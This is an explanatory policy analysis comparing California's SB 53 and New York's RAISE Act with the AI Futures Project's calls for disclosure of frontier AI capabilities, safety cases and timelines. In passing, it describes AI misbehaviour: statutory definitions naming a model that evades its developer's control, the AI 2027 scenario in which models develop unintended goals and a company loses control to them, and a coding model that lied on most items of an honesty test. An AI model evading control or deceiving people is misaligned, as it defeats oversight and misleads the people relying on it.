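# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared with the disclosure the AI 2027 authors ask for

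## The two state laws and the AI 2027 scenario

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

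The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, wants companies to disclose much more, including what their unreleased models can do. Its best-known work is AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research inside one company. How adequate the two laws look depends a lot on how plausible that scenario is and how soon something like it could happen.

### How the laws came about

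Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He then convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies describe their own safety work and outsiders get some means of checking the description.

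Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In the findings that open the statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature endorses the working group's principles. It also explains that a law was needed because, although the major developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

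New York took longer than California to finalize its law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers. The rewrite was a "chapter amendment", which New York uses to change a bill that the governor has agreed to sign. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced much of the original with California's language, including the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. Some differences remain, such as New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

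### What the terms mean

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

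Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Size and revenue are rough proxies for danger. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent, so both laws treat the theft of weights as a safety matter as well as a commercial one.

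Internal deployment means a company's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, without releasing it to outsiders. California's statute defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A company that uses a new model across its own research teams has therefore not deployed it under the statute, and does not have to publish the transparency report that must accompany a release. Other provisions in both laws cover what California's statute calls "internal use".

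Catastrophic risk is the term on which nearly everything else hangs. In AGORA's text of SB 53 it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
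- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. On a plain reading, a billion dollars lost through thousands of unconnected small frauds would not count either, since no single incident caused the loss.

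New York's definition is close to identical. The only substantive difference in Wiley's summary is that a model evading control counts only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This phrase is a little circular because it uses the term it helps to define, and it presumably gives developers more room to argue that a minor escape falls outside the law.

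Neither definition lists the automation of AI research. A company could hand its whole research programme to its models without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, unless it could foresee that one of the listed kinds of conduct would follow.

### Who enforces them

In California, frontier developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of models. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

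New York gives the equivalent job to a new office within its Department of Financial Services (DFS). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The DFS office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that fails to file or correct a statement of its ownership. Unlike OES under SB 53, the office can also write new reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so New York's requirements could expand without another vote of the legislature.

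Congress could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Wiley notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard to replace separate state laws.

### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, forecast the future of AI at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He was already known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is a friendly source, since he helped write AI 2027.

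AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. The systems take over first the coding and then the research, and each generation helps build the next. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself for long stretches, so the public, and for a time most of the government, knows little about what they can do. Later models develop goals their makers did not intend. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and loses control to its AIs, and in the other it slows down in time to keep control of them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario and describes a July 2026 follow-up by the same group, which proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, until 2040.

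### The authors' timelines

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the year in the scenario's title was the authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely. It was never a confident prediction, and their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

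| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecasts lengthened for most of a year and then began to shorten. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new forecasting model, which accounted for part of the lengthening. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because the project now expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. The reversal followed a run of strong results in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's "time horizon" from 5.5 months to 4. This measure,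 from the evaluation group METR, is the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Both men moved their forecasts for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, which gives the approximate dates in the last row.

The latest update, of 16 August 2026, describes the authors' timelines as slightly shorter again. A reader's comment beneath the AI Futures Project's post gives Kokotajlo's new median for expert-level AI as November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. That is roughly his view when AI 2027 came out. Lifland's timelines remain several years longer. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he said the gap had stayed about the same and agreed that this was somewhat concerning. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), delivered to a subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that companies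 will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

The authors' favoured method for the August figures starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He guesses that coding will be fully automated, meaning that the leading company would rather lose all its human engineers than its AI coders, when uplift reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

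Each of those inputs is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate it, and a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR believes its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. One reader objected that even a large speed-up does not show that AI can do without programmers. The reply in the comments was that the handover will be gradual, so uplift will track it, which is reasonable but hard to test in advance.

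Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, give similar dates, which gives Kokotajlo some confidence. A sceptic would naturally put little weight on this agreement, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

The AI 2027 authors now estimate that AI is progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. The scenario puts full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. The scenario has been wrong in other respects, most visibly in having China merge its AI projects by mid-2026. All the August forecasts also assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

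### Why short timelines make secrecy matter more

If AI improves slowly, a company that doesn't disclose an unreleased model does the public little harm. The model comes out within months, anyone can test it, and legislators have years to react.

Automated research would make the same delay before release cover more progress. If a company holds a model back for six months at today's pace of research, outsiders are six months behind. If the model made research four times as fast, they would be behind by what is now two years of progress, and the model they finally examined would no longer be the most important one. The most consequential period would also come before release, while the company was using the model to build its successor.

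Governments would also have less time to respond. The RAISE Act takes effect eighteen months after it passed. A bill that passed in December 2026 with the same delay would take effect in June 2028, five months before Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI.

Fewer people would understand what was going on, even inside the company. Kokotajlo told the senators that humans, who now resemble managers of AI employees, would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on AI-written explanations of events. A handful of executives might then be the only people able to raise the alarm, but they might be poorly informed themselves, and a company cannot disclose what nobody in it understands.

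The argument depends more on how much AI speeds up research than on when expert-level AI arrives. Expert-level AI could arrive in 2028 and still leave outsiders only modestly behind if experiments, chips or training time held research back. The AI Futures Project has moved some way in this direction. Its August model accounts for the time needed to retrain models with each new improvement, which lowers the odds of a very fast takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo still expect the later stages to go faster than the model predicts. Even Lifland's dates, in the early 2030s, leave only a few legislative sessions, and by then the disclosure habits companies form under the present laws may be hard to change.

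## What the AI 2027 authors ask companies to disclose

Kokotajlo asked for disclosure well before AI 2027 came out. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed the following month. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that he liked its whistleblower protections and its steps towards transparency and democratic control of a technology he called "completely unregulated".

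He and his colleagues have since asked for much more. A state legislature could enact most of their requests from 2024 and 2025. But their 2026 plan assumes an agreement between the United States and China, which no state can negotiate, so it would be unfair to fault SB 53 or the RAISE Act for falling short of it.

### The 2024 proposal with Dean Ball

After the veto, Kokotajlo wrote an article with Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of SB 1047's best-known critics. They still disagreed about the bill, but both were deeply unsure how far AI would advance over the next decade, and both thought a few companies held too much of the relevant knowledge. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published by the Foundation for American Innovation and also in *Time*, they argued that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy when even many experts do not know what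 the companies are building. They proposed four measures, any of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

The most novel request is that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, even if release is months away. The company would disclose only that the capability exists and could keep the method secret. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement for the company without naming it.

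The trigger for disclosure is the weak point because the company's own safety plan would determine what counts as a major capability. A company with vague or very high thresholds would rarely have to disclose anything. Skill at AI research, which matters most under short timelines, would count only if the plan listed it.

Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish the model specification, the document stating the goals and principles a company trains its model to follow. Users could then tell intended behaviour from unintended, and outsiders could spot mistakes in the document. They gave most weight to the democratic argument that people deserve to know what AI is trained to do as it spreads through the economy and government.

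The third measure was to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system will not cause catastrophic harm in a given use. These would cover internal models as well as released ones, and companies could redact sensitive parts. A company with a poor safety case would face criticism and might receive advice, but it could still proceed because no regulator would have to approve the safety case.

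For whistleblower protection, the two men started from the final text of SB 1047. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, Kokotajlo himself risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and his public account of this led to the 2024 "right to warn" letter from AI company employees.

The proposal contains almost nothing to stop a company from lying, apart from the chance that an employee will expose it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed both men for The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, liked the four measures but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith. He also wanted the law to require third-party testing.

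### Where Ball and Kokotajlo differ

In the same interview, Ball said that any rule is likely to worsen, in some important way, the problem it addresses. He also thinks that institutions adopt new technology more slowly than most people expect, so some of the hype about AI, and some of the risks, seem overblown to him. But the accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had made it hard for Ball to discount Kokotajlo's warnings about catastrophe.

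Ball's later draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require transparency from frontier developers and restrain other regulation through a three-year "national learning period". The period is meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules, presumably mainly from state laws. Ball was advising the White House on AI by the time Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quoted the 2024 proposal.

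Ball's support is evidence that the four measures make sense even if powerful AI doesn't arrive soon. If AI turns out to matter only as much as smartphones did, publishing a model specification takes little effort and still helps users. But Ball put his name only to the 2024 proposal, so his support doesn't show that he agrees with what Kokotajlo asked for afterwards.

### The requests of 2025

Kokotajlo drafted the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* about a year before he published it in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the essay's term for expert-level AI. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and expected this delay to grow as they automated their research. A few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest systems were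 trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

He did not think telling the White House would be enough. A company that confided in the president early could gain an ally against its whistleblowers, who would then look like traitors. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak.

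So most of his requests involve the public. He wanted chief executives to say openly that training AGI in secret would be wrong and to promise not to do it. He then suggested commitments, backed by regulation, that would make the promise hard to break unnoticed:

- once its models reach agreed benchmark scores, a company posts a public leaderboard showing its best internal results on every capability measure of interest;
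- at least ten thousand outside researchers get heavily monitored access to every model the company still uses internally;
- the company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comment;
- employees can criticise the safety case publicly without having their posts vetted.

Access to the model goes well beyond the 2024 proposal, under which outsiders would learn that a capability existed. With access, they could test the model themselves and look for problems the company had missed. Kokotajlo estimated that his measures would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to work on the safety cases and the models. He was less sure of these particular policies than of the danger they were meant to address.

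In June, the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* described what a world ready for very fast AI progress would look like. It is written for general readers and is closer to a list of hopes than to draft legislation. One important addition is that companies would report how much AI is speeding up their own research, using staff surveys and uplift studies. METR's figures and Anthropic's staff surveys showed that these two methods can produce very different answers, so a company's estimate would be of little use unless it also published its method.

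By June the project had also raised its demands on safety cases. A company would have to argue either that its AIs are not working against it or that they could not put humanity on a catastrophic path even if they were. If the argument was too weak, the company would refrain from developing or deploying better AIs. In 2024 Kokotajlo and Ball had asked only for publication and comment. Because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, the 2024 version is the fairer test of them.

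In the June vision, the model specification and the system prompt are both public. The system prompt is the hidden text that precedes a user's conversation and tells the model how to behave. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, from the same year, recommends that governments consider requiring publication. It would let companies black out dangerous passages if they justify each redaction.

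Later in 2025, in a post on Europe's AI rules, the AI Futures Project asked companies to tell governments how capable their internal models are and how well they protect them. Officials who watch capabilities rise can hire people and prepare, which they probably can't do if they first hear of a superhuman AI researcher in a late-night call to the president. This request is in slight tension with Kokotajlo's warning in April about the White House becoming a co-conspirator. The most likely explanation is that the authors want governments to know nearly everything and the public to know as much as security allows. In the same post, they accepted that companies should not have to publish everything they give to regulators.

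### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments do not trust each other, so each needs to see what the other's AI developers are doing. *AI 2040* therefore calls for "total research transparency", with developers publishing nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code and records of training runs, as it happens.

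The plan separates data centres that only run finished models for customers from those that carry out research and training. Customers' conversations would stay as private as they are today, while inspectors from both countries would be on site at the research centres. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the newest models, as the companies' own staff do.

Model weights would stay secret. To make them hard to steal, the plan limits all data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second, so a terabyte would take about eleven and a half days to get out. It also puts a copy of everything that leaves in a public database.

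The authors compared this arrangement with three others. For those that allow new research, they estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak, which matters because a secret project could use it to break the agreement.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation | About 67% |
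| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, perhaps with redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors cannot leave or communicate out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research takes place | No estimate |

The authors call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. By their estimates, nearly half of the progress would still leak under filtered transparency, because researchers go home at night and can remember an algorithm. Giving up public scrutiny would cut leakage by only 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 14% would require confining the researchers.

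The authors prefer total transparency mainly because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Regulators who rely on company employees for technical advice are getting it from people with a large conflict of interest, whereas open research would let anyone check a safety case. A METR researcher supported this view from experience on the blog Planned Obsolescence. While preparing a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which left little room for finding problems nobody had thought of.

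The same researcher called the plan "a very tall order" because it would wipe out most of the companies' valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. The authors concede that companies and much of the executive branch would probably oppose it. They also worry that companies unable to hide their results might avoid research that could make them look bad.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules are easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. That view gives American disclosure laws a larger role than the scenario does, though California and New York still couldn't enact total research transparency.

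### Whether disclosure helps rivals

Kokotajlo once agreed with the main objection to these proposals. If a company announces a milestone, its competitors learn that the milestone is reachable, and they and their investors have a reason to hurry. A closer race leaves less time for safety work, and the company that skips the most of it may win.

He explained in the April 2025 essay why he had changed his mind. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can no matter what anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have, even if the American public does not. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since it kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner because of disclosure, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this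 drawback.

Other American companies and the developers of openly available models probably cannot spy on OpenAI or Anthropic as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they could learn something new from a published score. It might show which lines of research work and help these developers raise money for similar work. Giving ten thousand researchers access to a model might also let someone train a copycat on its answers, although monitoring and usage limits would make that harder.

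On the other hand, investors and people in the industry may already have a fair idea of what each company has. If so, disclosure would mostly inform legislators and the public, who can easily dismiss rumours as hype. The main disagreement is about how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and Kokotajlo's essay offers an analogy for this but no estimate.

His reply is also in some tension with his wish for better security. He expects little harm from telling Beijing what American models can do, partly because he expects Chinese spies to know already. If companies protected themselves better, those spies would know less, and a public leaderboard would reveal more.

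The objection matters more for some requests than for others. A rival learns little of use from a model specification and nothing from a whistleblower protection law. Safety cases could reveal more, which is why the authors allow redactions. The objection is strongest against disclosing internal capabilities, but the 2024 proposal limits the damage by letting companies keep their methods secret.

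AI 2040 deliberately has companies share their algorithms. It argues that a company has little reason to race for a discovery that its competitors will see at once. This works only if the competitors are under the same rule, so a single state could not rely on this effect. One commenter on the plan raised the possibility that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, beyond the reach of data-centre inspectors. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would probably damage public understanding of the risks, but was open to restrictions if there were the political will and the drawbacks were manageable.

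### What the authors said about the two laws

The authors commented on SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, when both were still bills. The comments come at the end of their post on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which tells companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Futures Project wrote that the state bills "do many of the right things", but that state regulation can achieve only so much and the country needed federal rules similar to the Code. It also said SB 53 went further than the Code in protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to publish their safety documents. These remarks predate Newsom's signature and New York's 2026 rewrite, so they apply to the general approach rather than the final texts.

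The authors did not spell out the limits of state law, but their doubts about the Code probably apply to it too. They expected companies close to AGI to release fewer models and use more of them internally, which would leave regulators without the reports that accompany a release. They also doubted that fines would restrain a company betting everything on AGI. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

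In the 2026 Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo was less enthusiastic about modest transparency laws. He was discussing the fictional AI Transparency Act that Congress passes in 2027 in AI 2040, and he described reforms of that sort as good but not enough to change the situation, because the race continues. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the nearest real equivalents to that act, and there is no obvious reason he would think they change much more.

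### A checklist for the laws

The near-term requests reduce to seven items. They leave out total research transparency, which depends on an international agreement.

1. Internal capabilities: the company discloses what its unreleased models can do, including how much they speed up its own AI research.
2. Speed of disclosure: the public hears when the company first observes a major capability, instead of when it releases the model. The authors set no deadline in days.
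3. Model specification: the company publishes the goals and rules it trains its models to follow, along with the system prompt, and justifies any redactions.
4. Safety cases: the company publishes its argument that its models, including internal ones, will not cause a catastrophe. Approval by a regulator was not part of the 2024 request.
5. Employee warnings: staff can report extreme risks as well as breaches of the law without retaliation, and can criticise the company's safety case in public.
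6. Outside checking: independent researchers can test the models the company uses internally, and government agencies and nonprofits regularly interview its leading researchers.
7. Weight security: the company tells the government how well it protects its model weights, and against what kind of attacker.

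## Publishing a safety framework and a transparency report

Both laws require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering all its frontier models and a transparency report for each new model it releases. New York copied these duties from California almost word for word. Together, the two documents are the closest either law comes to the safety cases that the AI 2027 authors want. This section draws on the text of the statutes, using AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

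### Which developers the laws cover

A developer first has to work out whether it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Both definitions refer to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model using little computing power therefore seems to fall outside both laws, even if the result is as capable as the original. Companies that only host models or build products on them also seem to fall outside, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

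A developer's obligations then depend on whether its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds the $500 million threshold. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment but no revenue would count as a smaller developer, however capable its models were.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
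| Publish a transparency report at release | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking these duties | None | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later violations in New York |

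A smaller developer that lies about the dangers of its model breaks the law in both states, but as the last row shows, neither act sets a penalty for this, which makes the prohibition considerably weaker. Other laws, such as those against fraud, might still apply.

### What the framework must contain

A large developer has to write its framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

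1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
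5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that it actually carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

New York requires developers to describe the same ten matters "in detail". That phrase could support a demand for more than generalities, but the law is not yet in force and nobody has tested the phrase.

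The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither law requires advance notice, so a company can weaken its framework and explain why up to 30 days later. Neither sets a standard for the justification.

A year is also a long time between reviews if AI timelines are short. If the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it will grow about fivefold from one annual review to the next.

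### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Most of the required information would appear on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

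A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model. It can put all of this in a system card, the long technical document that the leading companies already publish with their models.

The word "summaries" gives developers a lot of latitude. Neither law sets a minimum level of detail or requires a company to publish the tests it ran. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the disclosure of testing among the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 dropped. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by reporting that it used none.

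Developers also have some control over when a report is due, because each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from February 2026, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

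Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, and judged Google against Google's own framework. If the inference is right, the public had access to a much stronger model for seven days with no published assessment of it. Whether that would violate SB 53 depends largely on whether the modification was substantial. Under the statute, each company addresses that question in its own framework.

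### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason permits, and keep the full text for five years.

The AI 2027 authors accept redactions too, if the company justifies them. But trade secrets are a broad category in AI, where a training method or even a test result can be commercially valuable. Neither law requires an official to check that a redaction was necessary. The five-year rule at least preserves the redacted text in case an investigator asks for it.

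The rules on honesty are stronger. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. These rules are not limited to the two required documents, so they presumably cover blog posts and interviews. Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal had almost no such rules.

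SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest assurance that turned out to be wrong might therefore be legal, but not if it was careless. Where the science of testing is immature, a company can defend a wide range of conclusions as reasonable. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with the lighter report for smaller developers and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

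### Penalties and New York's additions

A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. New York's statute caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" that amount. In both states the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Both texts leave unclear whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many, which could affect the total penalty more than the cap does.

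Earlier bills set far higher penalties. SB 1047 capped them at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a billion-dollar training run, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. New York's original bill set the caps at $10 million and $30 million.

By Gallagher's figures, Anthropic was taking in nearly $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A $1 million penalty alone is unlikely to change a company's decision about a major release at that rate of income. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety plan might do more, since customers and investors would notice it.

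New York also has some requirements that California lacks. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the DFS office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners, but no information about what its models can do. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change.

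Large developers also pay for the office, each contributing a share of its running costs. California charges no such fee.

New York's office can add requirements by regulation, and this difference is the most likely to matter in the long run. The statute's examples include requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. California's OES can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

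### Holding a company to its own plan

Neither law sets a capability threshold, prescribes a safeguard or specifies when a company must stop. The company makes those choices in its framework, and the law then requires the company to follow them.

New York's original bill would also have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the company's own plan allowed it. The 2026 rewrite dropped that prohibition.

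There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide the content. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. Anthropic cited SB 53's flexibility as one reason it endorsed the bill.

Enforcing a self-written plan can also be useful when the plan is precise. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI committed in a published framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could penalise xAI then, but California's attorney general could now take a large developer to court for doing the same.

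But this gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found the framework much thinner than the company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy, because it listed tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could abandon them without breaking the law. In February 2026 it dropped the central one, a promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

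Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account is a problem for anyone who wants the law to enforce strict commitments of this type. Legal penalties would presumably add to the pressure, and the company would still judge whether its own model had the relevant capabilities.

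### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

These rules had their first public test on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity.

The argument was about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column beside it contains the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

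In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

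OpenAI had already made this argument in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). There, the company describes the framework's wording as "ambiguous", accepts that it could suggest the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy, and promises to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

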